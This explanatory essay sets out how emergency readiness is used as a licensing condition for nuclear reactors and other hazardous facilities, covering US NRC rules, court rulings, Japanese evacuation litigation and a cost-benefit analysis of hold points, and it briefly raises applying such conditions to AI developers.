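# Emergency readiness as a condition for licensing hazardous technologies, and how it is verified

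## What a readiness condition is

In the United States, a company that has built a nuclear reactor can get a licence to load the fuel and run at up to 5 percent of rated power before anyone has judged whether the surrounding towns could cope with an accident. To go above 5 percent, it needs a further finding from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. That finding covers the readiness of county and state authorities as well as the plant's own staff, so a reactor with no technical faults may still have to stay at 5 percent.

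A readiness condition forbids an activity from starting, or from going beyond a stated level, until someone has shown the capability to respond to an emergency. Governments use such conditions for nuclear plants, offshore wells, passenger aircraft and large chemical works. Most safety rules in these industries aim to prevent accidents, whereas a readiness condition concerns what people could do if one happened anyway. Nuclear power has the most elaborate version, so much of the vocabulary comes from there. A newer question is whether a similar condition could bind a company that builds advanced AI models, and the answer depends a good deal on how the older conditions work in practice.

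### The terms

A licence is a public authority's permission for an activity that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority can refuse it, limit it or attach terms to it. A hold point is a stage in a project that the operator may not pass until it has met a condition. One licence can contain several hold points, and the same condition can apply at more than one of them.

As of 13 July 2026, the American reactor rule, *Emergency plans* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), sets different hold points for different types of licence. A company that applies for an operating licence after building the plant meets the hold point at 5 percent power. A company that applies for a combined licence, a single permit to build and run a plant, needs the NRC's finding on emergency preparedness before it gets the licence, and meets another hold point before it loads fuel. The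 NRC makes no new finding on preparedness when it renews a licence. Readiness is therefore a condition of the licensing decision only once, early in the plant's life, and after that it depends on continuing duties such as periodic exercises.

An emergency plan is a document in which an operator or public authority sets out who does what in an accident. It is evidence of how they intend to respond, but it does not show that they can.

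Off-site response means protective action outside the operator's premises. For a reactor this includes warning residents, telling them to shelter or leave, giving out potassium iodide tablets and keeping contaminated food off the market. Police, county officials and state agencies usually do this work, and the operator does not command them. They plan for emergency planning zones around the reactor. For a large American reactor, these extend about 10 miles for exposure to the radioactive plume and about 50 miles for contaminated food and water. Under the eCFR's *Review and Approval of State and Local Radiological Emergency Plans and Preparedness*, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) reviews state and local preparedness. The NRC assesses the operator's preparedness and makes the overall finding.

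Under this division of labour, an applicant can fail to meet the condition through no fault of its own, because a county refuses to take part. The reactor rule addresses this by letting the NRC presume that local officials would generally follow the applicant's own plan in a real emergency, provided the applicant has tried in good faith to involve the county.

Verification is checking a claim of readiness against evidence the claimant does not control. An operator's report on its own drill is a claim, which outside evaluators can verify by choosing the scenario, watching the drill and keeping their own notes. Third-party assurance is a judgement of compliance by a body that is neither the operator nor the regulator, such as an engineering firm that certifies a piece of equipment. FEMA comes close to this role for nuclear plants because it neither runs nor licenses them, though it is a federal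 agency rather than a private certifier. Its findings stand in an NRC licensing proceeding unless someone rebuts them.

### A plan, the resources, a response that works

"The operator is ready" can mean that a plan exists, that the resources in the plan exist, or that the response works when people try it. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

For the warning of residents near a reactor, the plan claim is true if a document names the person at the plant who makes the call and the official who decides to sound the sirens. An inspector can check this by reading the document. The resource claim is true if the sirens are where the map shows them, their batteries hold a charge, and someone is on shift at any hour to answer the phone. The inspector has to check this on site, and more than once, because batteries die and people change jobs. Reading documents and counting equipment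 cannot establish the performance claim, which is true if the shift crew, facing a simulated accident, classifies it correctly and reaches the official, and the official orders the warning in time for residents to act on it.

A plan can be good even if the sirens it relies on are missing, and working sirens are no use if the shift supervisor hesitates for an hour. Performance is not the only thing worth verifying, though, because a successful exercise shows only that one crew handled one scenario on one day. The American standards also require each principal response organisation to be able to staff its response continuously, and rosters and contracts are better evidence of that than an exercise that finishes by mid-afternoon.

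The American standard of proof is "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. On its face this is a claim about performance, but most of the rule's sixteen planning standards concern assignments, procedures, arrangements or equipment. One requires general plans for recovery and re-entry, which need only exist on paper. Another requires resources, in the form of adequate emergency facilities and equipment that are "provided and maintained". Only one of the sixteen deals with exercises, and its wording ("are (will be) conducted") lets an applicant meet it by committing to hold them.

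FEMA must judge whether off-site plans are adequate and whether there is reasonable assurance that the authorities can implement them. Under the reactor rule, it too bases this judgement primarily on a review of the plans. Under the memorandum of understanding between the two agencies, in the copy on CustomsMobile, FEMA bases its interim findings on the plans currently available and, "if appropriate", on the results of joint exercises.

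The American condition is more than a review of documents because an operator must also successfully complete a preoperational exercise before it first loads fuel or runs at power. According to the NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the exercise is meant to ensure both that the staff are ready to carry out the plan and that the plan as written is acceptable. An evaluator who treats every failure as a training problem will miss flaws in the plan itself.

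The word "performance" can also cause confusion. A performance-based requirement states the result to be achieved and leaves the means to the operator. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created a route of this kind for small and novel reactors. Writing a rule this way does not determine what evidence the regulator will accept, and a regulator could in principle accept a calculation as proof of a result that nobody has ever tried to produce.

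### The last layer of protection

Engineers call a series of safeguards, each backing up the one before, defence in depth. In a nuclear plant, careful design and construction keep faults rare, and control systems and operators correct those that occur. If correction fails, safety systems shut the reactor down and cool it. If the fuel still melts, a containment building holds back the radioactive material. Off-site response comes last and deals only with harm the earlier safeguards did not prevent.

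Emergency response cannot replace the earlier safeguards, and not only because it comes after them. It can reduce the number of people who receive a dangerous dose, but it does not protect the reactor or prevent contamination of the surrounding land. It also causes harm. The NRC's 2026 proposal would reserve prompt evacuation for the most severe incidents because protective actions carry risks, and it cites a 2021 study of the non-radiological health effects of evacuation and relocation. A company that relied on evacuation as its main safeguard would be planning to expose people to those effects.

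Better prevention can reduce the response planning a plant needs, because the NRC scales planning to the hazard. For a small or novel reactor, an applicant who can show that the projected dose from an accident stays below 1 rem over 96 hours (10 millisieverts, roughly three years of natural background radiation in the United States) may need no planning zone. If the zone stops at the site boundary, the NRC makes no finding on off-site plans. But nothing in the emergency-planning rule lets an applicant offer a faster evacuation in exchange for a weaker containment.

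The NRC says that an emergency plan exists partly to deal with "uncertainty and unknowns in the design and operation of the facility". But if analyses of the design determine the size of the zone, an analysis that understates the risk also shrinks the zone, which weakens the plan meant to protect against such mistakes. The NRC answers that responders can extend their actions beyond the zone in a real accident, and that some of the analyses for small reactors start from deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the release. That seems a fair answer for the plant's own staff and monitoring equipment, but it is less convincing for a town that has never rehearsed an emergency response.

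### Four regimes compared

The table compares the reactor rule with three others. The offshore row covers American rules for wells that use a floating rig or have their sealing equipment on the seabed. The aircraft row covers American certification standards for large passenger aircraft. The chemical row covers sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances under the European Union's 2012 directive on major-accident hazards, usually called Seveso III after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976.

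| Regime | What the applicant must show | When | To whom | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (US) | Reasonable assurance that the operator and public authorities can and will take adequate protective measures | Before a licence to run above 5 percent power, or before a combined licence; a successful exercise before fuel loading or power operation | The NRC, with FEMA's findings on off-site plans | The NRC may refuse the licence. The applicant may argue that the gaps are not significant, that interim measures compensate for them, or that there are other compelling reasons to operate |
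| Offshore wells (US) | Access to equipment that can cap or contain a blowout at the seabed, and the ability to deploy it | Before the regulator approves the drilling permit | The federal offshore safety regulator | No permit to drill |
| Passenger aircraft (US) | That a full load of passengers and crew can get out within 90 seconds, for aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats | Before certification of the aircraft type | The Federal Aviation Administration | No certificate for that seating capacity |
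| Major chemical sites (EU) | A safety report, an internal emergency plan, and the information that public authorities need for an external plan | Before a new site starts operating | The national authority | The authority must prohibit operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient, and may do so if documents are missing |

The nuclear row follows the July 2026 text. The other rows outline the rules, so anyone drafting from them should check the current text first.

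The chemical row mostly contains claims about plans, the offshore row claims about resources, and the aircraft row claims about performance. The nuclear row combines all three. These differences depend more on what an applicant can practically demonstrate than on how strict the regulator is. A manufacturer can stage an aircraft evacuation because it takes a minute and a half and involves only the people in one cabin. Nobody can stage a real blowout on the seabed, and the residents of a county will not all leave for a rehearsal. Before using the aircraft standard as a model, a drafter should check whether people can act out the accident in question from beginning to end.

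The nuclear row is also the one whose rules are under revision. The July 2026 proposal would keep the preoperational exercise but drop the requirement to hold it within two years of licensing or of the scheduled fuel loading, so a delayed project would not have to repeat it. It would also let reactors of every size use the performance-based route and reduce planning zones to a general range of about 2 to 10 miles. Applicants would no longer have to submit the response plans of state and local governments, but would have to describe how they had coordinated with those governments. According to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026), the final rule should appear in December. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which takes its dates from the NRC's list, gives 26 February 2027. The existing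 rule applies until the final one takes effect.

### The order of the work

Anyone writing or judging a readiness condition follows a fixed order. They first decide whether the activity should wait for readiness at all, and at which hold point. They then specify what the applicant must show, test the response in practice, and have people the applicant does not control check the evidence. Finally, they rule on the result, with refusal a real possibility. Shortcuts in the early steps cause problems in the later ones. If the condition specifies only a plan, evaluators have no standard for judging an exercise, and a regulator that never settled what counts as failure will have to settle it while a finished plant stands idle.

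## Deciding whether the licence should wait for readiness

A government can promote emergency readiness at a plant without delaying its licence. It can let the plant start and send inspectors afterwards, with power to fine the operator or order a shutdown. It can make the operator liable for harm that a better response would have averted. It can also oblige the operator and the local authorities to plan for accidents, without making the licence depend on the result. All of these look cheaper than withholding the licence until the plant is ready, because a finished plant does not stand idle while officials argue about emergency arrangements such as sirens.

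Each alternative to a hold point has a drawback. An inspector who finds a running plant unready has to cut off customers who already use its power, whereas a licensing authority only has to withhold permission. Liability reaches the operator but not the police and county officials who would carry out an evacuation, and a company that could never pay for a very large accident has little reason to spend money reducing the losses it would not bear. A duty to plan is only as strong as the penalty for neglecting it. After an accident, the United States chose a hold point. Japan relies mostly on the duty to plan, though a court there once imposed a hold point.

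### The American rule of 1980

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Until then, state and local governments had drawn up off-site emergency plans voluntarily, if at all, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1984). A presidential commission found that "an atmosphere of almost total confusion" had dominated the off-site response. It recommended that no utility get an operating licence until state authorities had written a plan, FEMA had evaluated it and the means to carry it out were in place.

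In August 1980, the NRC made the finding of reasonable assurance a condition of the operating licence. It said it now regarded emergency planning as equivalent to siting and design in protecting the public, so a sound reactor design and a suitable site were no longer enough for an applicant to get a licence.

The accident was strong evidence against voluntary planning, but weaker evidence for withholding the licence until readiness is shown, because nobody had yet tried compulsory off-site planning enforced by inspection. The case for withholding the licence has to rest on other grounds, mainly on how applicants change their behaviour when they know the licence depends on readiness.

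### Why the hold point sits at 5 percent

A hold point can come too early or too late. Opponents of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire asked the NRC to consider revoking its construction permit because, they argued, nobody could evacuate the surrounding area in an emergency. The NRC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 1982. According to ELR's summary of *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. NRC* (1982), the company had not violated its permit and construction itself did not threaten public safety. The safety point is right, but if the regulator waits until the plant is finished to decide whether evacuation is feasible, the company will already have spent the money and the regulator will find it harder to refuse a licence.

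The 1980 rule made no distinction between full power and the low-power tests that come before it. The NRC drew one in 1982, and *Final Amendment to 10 CFR Part 50 and to Appendix E* (Dircks, 1982) gives the reasons. A reactor that runs briefly at low power builds up much less radioactive material, and the systems that limit the consequences of an accident have less to handle. Accidents also develop more slowly. Even in an unlikely sequence that released radioactive material into the containment, there would be at least 10 hours to take precautions for people nearby. In three licensing cases, NRC staff had estimated the risk at low power to be several orders of magnitude lower than at full power.

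The NRC received 43 letters opposing the change and 18 supporting it. Some objected that testing is when operators know a plant least well and when hidden defects come to light. The NRC agreed that this might raise the risk slightly but thought other factors outweighed it. Others pointed out that small research reactors still needed off-site plans, although they held about as much radioactive material as a large reactor would accumulate at up to 5 percent power. The NRC replied that research reactors lack large containments and often stand in densely populated areas. That is reasonable, but it also means that the danger depends on the containment and the nearby population as well as the power level, so a single percentage can only be a rough threshold.

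Below 5 percent power, the NRC still reviews the offsite parts of the operator's own plan, such as arrangements to notify local authorities and treat contaminated casualties. Before the first reactor at a site exceeds 5 percent, the NRC's *Appendix E to Part 50* also requires the operator to demonstrate that the means exist to alert and instruct everyone in the plume zone, with a design target of about 15 minutes. For a time, a licensing board's approval of operation above 5 percent took effect only after the commissioners had reviewed it, according to an appeals court opinion on Justia.

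This placement lets the company load fuel, gain experience with the live reactor and correct faults while public authorities finish their preparations. The licence depends on readiness only from the point where an accident could quickly hurt people outside the plant.

### The fight over exercise results

In a companion amendment, the NRC tried to take emergency exercises out of the licensing decision. An exercise still had to take place before a plant ran at full power, and the NRC promised to deal with any significant deficiencies before then. But it now classed exercises as part of operational inspection, so a licensing board could authorise full-power operation without considering one. The NRC reasoned that if an exercise took place early enough for a hearing to consider it, the plant's staff might not yet be in place and trained.

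The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the amendment, and in 1984 the D.C. Circuit struck it down by two votes to one. The Atomic Energy Act entitles interested parties to a hearing when the NRC licenses a plant, and the court took this to cover every factual issue material to the decision. Because the NRC conceded that it would rely on the exercise before issuing the licence, Judge Wald's opinion concluded that it could not exclude the results from the hearing, where residents might dispute them.

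The NRC had offered to reopen a closed hearing if an exercise exposed a fundamental defect in the plan. The court found this inadequate because the NRC could decline to reopen, and the Act gives parties a right to be heard. The NRC also compared exercises with the technical tests that engineers run before a plant starts, which had never required a hearing. The court thought the two quite different. In a test for leaks from the containment, the operator checks the result against a preset criterion, and NRC engineers are the right people to judge it. An emergency exercise had no such criteria, so the NRC had to weigh accounts from FEMA, the operator, and state and local officials, which might conflict. The court also thought outsiders could know as much as NRC staff about whether a community's plan would work.

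The ruling left the NRC considerable discretion. It could hold a short supplementary hearing shortly before full-power operation, confine it to fundamental flaws in the plan, and dismiss claims that lacked specific supporting facts. Judge MacKinnon, dissenting, thought the ruling demanded too much even with this discretion. He argued that Congress had left the NRC to define what a licence requires, and that the NRC had defined the preparedness finding as a prediction, which did not need the results of an exercise. He added that hearings cause delay, which is most expensive when a plant is nearly ready to run.

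The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1985, as an NRC paper records. Later decisions read the ruling narrowly. According to a quotation in the case listing for the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n* (1990), it established only that the NRC may not stop every party from ever raising, in a licensing hearing, an issue that the NRC agrees is material. Even on that reading, a regulator that makes a licence depend on evidence of readiness may also have to let other people contest the evidence, and the timetable needs to allow for that.

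### A court-made hold point in Japan

In Japan, the nuclear regulator can approve a reactor's restart before anyone has finished a workable evacuation plan, even though national guidelines set out what the authorities should plan for. The lawyer 大河 (2024) describes these guidelines in *能登半島地震を受けて、原発事故時の避難計画の問題*, a talk on evacuation planning after the Noto earthquake. In a general emergency, all residents within about 5 kilometres of the plant should leave at once. Within about 30 kilometres, the authorities should use radiation measurements to identify the worst-affected areas within hours and evacuate them, and then within about a day identify less contaminated areas for temporary relocation.

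Tokai No. 2, a nuclear plant about 110 kilometres from Tokyo, is the clearest case. It had been offline since the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and the regulator had approved its restart (JURIST, *Japan court blocks reopening of remodeled aging nuclear power plant*, 2021). In March 2021 the Mito District Court nevertheless barred the plant from operating. It sided with 224 residents who had sued in 2012 (AP, 2021). The court found no problem with the plant's protection against earthquakes and tsunamis (The Japan Times, 2021), so the residents won solely on the evacuation arrangements. About 940,000 people lived within 30 kilometres, and the judges called the arrangements "extremely inadequate to protect residents" and a possible infringement of their personal rights (translation by Japan Press Weekly, 2021).

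The operator, Japan Atomic Power, appealed to the Tokyo High Court. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, the company argued that it was premature for a court to judge the regional evacuation plan, which was still under consideration and not ready for government review. This confirms that the regulator's approval cannot have been based on a finished plan. It also raises the question disputed in the United States in 1982, whether a finding on readiness describes the present or predicts the future. The company has a point if the finding is a prediction, since it was then aiming to restart only in December 2022. But if the rule is that a plant may not run without a workable plan, an unfinished plan is a good reason to refuse, and the company can come back when it has a workable one.

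The appeal was still before the high court in January 2023, when RNA News' *Judge to be Changed Just Before Tokai Daini Nuclear Power Plant Appeals* (2023) covered a dispute over a judge who had earlier represented the state in litigation. As of December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled on the appeal.

Other Japanese courts have ruled differently. Sixteen people living within 30 kilometres of the Onagawa plant sued over its evacuation plan in May 2021, two months after the Mito judgment. They lost, and the Sendai High Court rejected their appeal in November 2024, a month after the reactor restarted, according to The Japan Times (2024). In July 2026 the Kyoto District Court dismissed a suit by about 3,400 people against two reactors at Oi. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that the evacuation plans ignored traffic congestion. The operator replied that central and local governments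 were drawing up disaster plans as part of their own responsibilities, according to Jiji Press' *محكمة يابانية ترفض دعوى لوقف تشغيل مفاعلين نوويين في محطة أوي*.

Local governments may also be able to delay a restart by withholding consent, though a prefecture can give its consent in return for promises. Niigata agreed to the restart of two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after confirming seven points with the national government. In November 2026 it received a progress report, which the small news site 日本時事新聞 covered in *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026). Work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned indoor shelters, and none of the 88 projects on evacuation routes was complete. The prefecture can still press for the road work, but it has already given its consent, which was its best means of getting that work done.

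### What waiting costs

Whether a licence should wait is partly a matter of arithmetic. Waiting pays if

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of an accident during the period in which the plant would otherwise run unready, L is the loss from the accident, r is the share of that loss a prepared response would avert, and C is the cost of the delay.

In an invented example, a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a serious accident that would cause $100 billion in losses, and a prepared response would avert 10 percent of them. Operating without that preparation therefore costs an expected $1 million a year. Leaving the finished plant idle costs $30 million a month, or $180 million for a six-month delay. In the second row of the table, the accident is a hundred times more likely.

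| Chance of an accident | Expected loss averted, six unready months | Expected loss averted, forty unready years | Cost of a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | $0.5 million | $40 million | $180 million |
| 1 in 100 a year | $50 million | $4 billion | $180 million |

At the lower probability, waiting does not pay even if the plant would otherwise stay unready for its whole working life. At the higher one, the answer depends on what would happen without the hold point. If the authorities would be ready six months later anyway, waiting spends $180 million to avert an expected $50 million. If they would never be ready, it averts $4 billion. (That figure simply multiplies the annual risk by forty. The chance of at least one accident in forty years is nearer 33 percent than 40, which brings the sum down to about $3.3 billion, and discounting future losses would lower it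 further.)

The case for waiting depends heavily on whether authorities would become ready without a wait. If a six-month wait only brings readiness forward by six months, it is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident exceeds about 1 in 28 a year. If the authorities would otherwise never be ready, the threshold falls to about 1 in 2,200 a year. Someone arguing for a hold point therefore needs evidence about how authorities behave without one, as well as an estimate of the risk.

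The same calculation supports the exemption for low-power tests. If the risk at low power is a thousandth of that at full power, in line with the NRC staff's "several orders of magnitude", operating at low power without emergency readiness has an expected cost of about $1,000 a year. Each day of delay costs about $1 million.

### What the sum leaves out

Nobody knows p to within a factor of a few, and allowing for that uncertainty can greatly raise the expected loss. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, but allows a 10 percent chance that a design flaw makes it 1 in 100. The average is then about 1 in 900. Over forty unready years, the expected loss averted by waiting rises from $40 million to about $436 million, and a wait that looked wasteful becomes worthwhile. Almost all of that increase comes from the possibility that the analyst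 is wrong about the plant. A confident point estimate of p is therefore a poor reason to go without an emergency plan.

The share that response averts is also uncertain, and it may be lowest when people most need the response. The Noto earthquake of January 2024 brought down buildings and cut roads, and 大河 argues from it that residents might be unable to shelter indoors or to leave. If the earthquake that damages a reactor also blocks the roads, a plan that works on an ordinary day averts much less than 10 percent. A low r weakens the case for waiting for such a plan, but it strengthens the case for checking whether the plan could still work after the event that triggers it, which a regulator can do at a hold point.

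Consent is harder to put into dollars. People near a plant bear a risk they did not choose, and many care whether someone checked the evacuation plan before the reactor started, regardless of the expected loss. Several of the objections Dircks recorded in 1982 were about trust. One was that people who do not believe the NRC may not follow instructions in an emergency. On that view, public trust is part of r, and a regulator that saves six months by skipping the check could end up with a plan that residents ignore. Nobody had measured how large this effect is, and the NRC answered mainly by restating its commitment to safety.

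The calculation's largest omission is that making the licence wait for readiness can itself prevent the delay. A company can prepare for an emergency while it builds the reactor, without postponing the plant's start. If it knows that the licence will wait for readiness, it has a strong reason to do so, and the delay may never happen. Suppose the hold point gets nine applicants in ten ready on time and delays the tenth by six months. The expected cost of delay falls from $180 million to $18 million per plant. If the plant would otherwise run unprepared for forty years, the benefit of the hold point then exceeds the cost of delay even at an accident risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, though the difference must still cover the cost of the preparations.

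There is some evidence for this effect, but it is ambiguous. In *CRGR Review of a Proposed Rule on Emergency Preparedness* (1990), Beckjord, the head of the NRC's research office, circulated a staff draft that would again have taken exercises out of the licensing decision. The staff noted that recent pre-licensing exercises at Comanche Peak, Shoreham and Seabrook had revealed no fundamental flaw in the plans. They attributed this to the inspectors' custom of spending two weeks examining facilities, procedures and staff before letting a utility hold the exercise. The draft used this record to argue that the licence need not depend on an exercise. But applicants may have done well because they prepared hard for an exercise their licence depended on, and three plants are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

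Waiting for readiness can have little effect on a plant while construction is unfinished, as at Tokai No. 2. In October 2026 its operator postponed the end of its safety works from December 2026 to February 2029, mainly because of defects in the foundations of a sea wall (日本時事新聞, *東海第二原発の安全対策工事、終了を2029年2月に延期 防潮堤の設計変更で2年2か月遅れ*, 2026). Until then the court's order on evacuation prevents little or no generation, and the local authorities have more than two years to produce a better plan.

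The pressure can also fall on the wrong party, as it did at Shoreham on Long Island, where local government opposed the plant and refused to prepare. The staff draft that Beckjord circulated described the utility as being "held hostage". The NRC had already partly addressed the problem in 1987 by adopting a presumption that officials would generally follow the utility's plan. In 1990 its staff weighed two further remedies. Requiring every utility to write a backup plan would prevent a crisis just before start-up but might tempt states to leave the planning to the company. Permitting a backup plan without requiring one would keep the states involved but leave a utility exposed if a state withdrew late. Under either remedy, an applicant can use the construction years well only if it knows from the start what it will have to show.

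## Writing the condition as planning standards or as required results

An order to "be ready" doesn't specify what an applicant must prepare or what an inspector should check. American nuclear rules make readiness checkable in two ways. Large reactors must meet sixteen planning standards, which mostly list arrangements that have to exist. Since December 2023, operators of small and novel reactors have been able to show instead, in drills and exercises, that their response team can carry out certain functions. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would let operators of all reactors choose either approach.

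### The sixteen planning standards

The reactor rule in the eCFR numbers the standards from 1 to 16 without grouping them. The table sorts them by purpose.

| Group | Standards | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 1 to 3 | Assigned responsibilities for every organisation, clear duties and enough staff on each shift, and arrangements for calling in help |
| Classification | 4 | A standard scale of emergencies tied to plant conditions and releases |
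| Notification | 5 to 7 | Procedures for telling authorities, responders and the public, with agreed messages, working communications and advance information for residents |
| Assessment | 8 and 9 | Emergency facilities and equipment, and methods for measuring or projecting the effects off site |
| Protective action | 10 to 13 | Choices among evacuation, sheltering and potassium iodide, exposure controls for emergency workers, medical care for contaminated casualties, and plans for recovery |
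| Training | 14 to 16 | Exercises and drills, correction of the faults they expose, training for responders, and trained planners who keep the plan current |

The operator must classify emergencies on a scale whose levels correspond to what the plant's instruments show, and state and local plans must rely on the operator's information when they set the minimum first steps off site. The shift crew matches a reading to a level, and the county looks up what that level requires, so nobody has to debate during an emergency whether the reading is serious. The drawback is that the county's first response depends on a company's description of its own accident.

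None of the sixteen standards contains a number. The operator must provide "adequate" staffing, "timely" reinforcement and "prompt" communications, and two competent inspectors could read those words differently.

### How notification becomes something to mark

To reduce disagreement, NRC and FEMA publish joint guidance, *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019), usually called NUREG-0654. It gives evaluation criteria for each standard, which both agencies use to judge the operator's plan and the plans of nearby state, local and tribal governments.

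The fifth standard, on notification, requires the operator and the authorities to have procedures for alerting one another and their own staff, and to settle in advance what the messages will contain. It also requires a means of warning everyone in the plume zone early and telling them clearly what to do. An evaluator with only this wording could confirm that the procedures and sirens existed but could not say how late a warning would have to be to fail the standard.

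Time limits fill that gap. According to FEMA (2019), the revised guidance added a criterion that operators must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes. This period starts when signs that the plant has reached an emergency threshold become available to the operators, even if they overlook them. Appendix E, the detailed annex to the reactor rule, then gives the operator 15 minutes from the declaration to notify state and local authorities. The target of about 15 minutes for alerting the public comes after that.

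Suppose the instruments in an exercise first show that the threshold has been reached at 10:00. The crew should declare an emergency by 10:15, and the county should hear of it within 15 minutes of the declaration. If officials decide at once to warn the public, residents should hear the sirens by about 10:45. An evaluator with a synchronised clock can time each step, and a crew that declares at 10:20 has missed the limit, whatever its reasons.

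Appendix E sets no limit in minutes for the officials' decision to warn the public, and requires only that they be able to make it promptly. This may be because the NRC licenses the operator and has no authority over a county executive. Drafters should still notice the omission, because a hesitant official can delay a warning more than a slow phone call can. Residents could wait an hour for a warning even if the operator met every limit that applies to it.

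In 1984, the D.C. Circuit found that emergency exercises lacked a preset criterion. A time limit also supplies one for part of the response, but it does not help with the parts that require judgement, such as choosing the right area to evacuate.

A time limit also doesn't measure the quality of a message. A message that arrives in 14 minutes but names the wrong towns is on time and still puts people in danger, so evaluators need separate criteria for content. FEMA moved the details of what a notification should contain from the joint guidance to its own programme manual. A county official who wants to know what a good message looks like may therefore have to consult the rule, then the guidance, then the manual.

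When the details are in guidance, the agencies can revise them without rewriting the rule, but the guidance can become hard to follow. The NRC and FEMA had issued four supplements and an addendum to the previous edition before they replaced it (Federal Register, 2019). Anyone drafting a similar condition should decide who will keep the criteria current, and should put the most important limits in the rule itself, where changing them takes a formal process.

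### Planning zones and evacuation times

The 10-mile plume zone comes from NUREG-0396, a December 1978 study of accidents at the two main types of water-cooled reactor. The 50-mile zone for food and water is based on the same study's assumptions. Planners adjust the edges to fit population, terrain, roads and administrative boundaries.

Inside the plume zone, authorities plan their actions in advance and begin them when the operator declares a General Emergency, the highest class, without waiting for measurements. In the larger zone, the danger is slower because it comes from contaminated products that people could keep eating or drinking for weeks or months. Authorities there have time to sample crops and milk and to keep contaminated supplies off the market. A circle with a 10-mile radius covers about 314 square miles, and one with a 50-mile radius covers about 7,850.

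Within the plume zone, officials have to choose between moving people and keeping them indoors. To decide, they need an evacuation time estimate, which the operator prepares and periodically updates. For example, engineers might expect a release in four hours when clearing the whole zone would take an estimated seven. If officials order everyone out, many residents will be in traffic when the plume arrives, and a car protects them less than a house would. If the nearest two miles can empty in two hours, officials might move those residents first and tell the others to stay indoors.

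The planning standard requires an estimate of evacuation time but sets no maximum. An estimate of 12 hours meets this requirement as well as an estimate of three, provided the operator has prepared it properly. An estimate alone would therefore not have satisfied the opponents of Seabrook. Officials can use it to see how long an evacuation would probably take, but whether that is acceptable is decided in the overall finding of reasonable assurance, which has no numerical threshold.

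### The performance-based alternative

The NRC created the alternative because some of its requirements focused on large water-cooled reactors, as it explained in the Federal Register (2023). It expected accidents in smaller and novel designs to develop more slowly and release less radioactive material. It excluded large reactors because they already had a framework and their operators had shown no clear interest in changing it.

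Under eCFR's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors, non-light-water reactors*, the response team must be able to demonstrate eight functions in drills or exercises:

- classify the event and repair or contain the fault
- protect people on site and recommend protective action to outside authorities
- notify responders and stay in contact with them
- keep command of the response
- staff the necessary roles
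- assess radiation, damage to the reactor core and releases
- plan for re-entry to the site
- criticise its own performance and correct the faults

An applicant using this route still has to hold an initial exercise, with the same two-year limit as other reactors.

The operator also keeps a list of performance objectives, which it must complete by the start of each quarter, and records of the objectives and their metrics for the previous eight quarters. An inspector can use those records to see whether performance is slipping, which a single successful exercise would not show. Because the operator writes the list, it could set easy objectives and meet them every quarter, so the inspector has to judge the objectives as well as the scores.

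This rule sets no 15-minute limit for notification. If the planning zone extends beyond the site, the plan must state how the operator will notify the people assigned to the emergency organisations, how they will validate the message, and how quickly the notification must be complete. The applicant proposes the time and the NRC reviews it. An applicant can justify a longer limit for a reactor whose accidents take a day to develop than for one whose core could melt in hours, but the NRC then has to check that accidents would develop that slowly.

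The label "performance-based" describes the rule's requirements for the plant's own staff better than its requirements for the surrounding county. For the off-site response, the rule mostly lists what the plan must describe, including contacts with governments, protective measures, an evacuation time estimate and the means of informing the public. The plan must also include exercises with off-site organisations, though members of the public do not have to take part. The rule does not require the operator to promise results that depend on local officials, such as a sheriff, because the operator does not command them.

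The NRC's regulatory guide *Performance-Based Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors, Non-Light-Water Reactors* describes methods of demonstrating compliance that NRC staff consider acceptable. An applicant with a conventional project can follow the guide and avoid having to justify a method of its own. The two styles may therefore differ less in practice than their names suggest, because a company that chose the flexible rule can still end up following detailed instructions.

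### How projected dose sets the zone

For reactors on this route, the applicant can size the plume zone by analyzing its own design. The applicant considers a range of possible accidents and their likelihoods. For each accident, it estimates which radioactive materials would escape, how much and how soon, then uses weather data to calculate the dose at different distances. The zone is the area where the projected dose exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours and where people would need prompt, predetermined protective measures.

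The NRC treats 1 rem as a planning threshold and does not require proof that no accident could produce a higher dose beyond the boundary. If some accidents would exceed 1 rem there, the applicant considers how likely they are and how quickly they would develop. A slow accident may leave time to measure the release and choose the area to evacuate while the accident is under way, in which case the NRC may accept a smaller planning zone or none.

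The result is sensitive to the estimated release. Suppose, for illustration, that dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5. The radius at which it drops to 1 rem is then

R = R₀ × k^(2/3)

where R₀ is the radius the applicant calculated and k is the factor by which the real release exceeds the assumed one. If the applicant calculated 1 mile and the release is twice as large as assumed, the true radius is about 1.6 miles. If the release is ten times as large, the radius is about 4.6 miles and the area more than 21 times what the applicant planned for.

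The NRC accepts that for doses below 25 rem, the inherent variability in these calculations can be on the order of kilometres, so the uncertainty may be as large as the zone itself if the zone is less than 2 miles. It concludes that the dose criterion should not be applied strictly at a boundary, and its draft guidance would show applicants how to allow for the variability. The regulator could respond more cautiously by setting a minimum zone size that no analysis can reduce.

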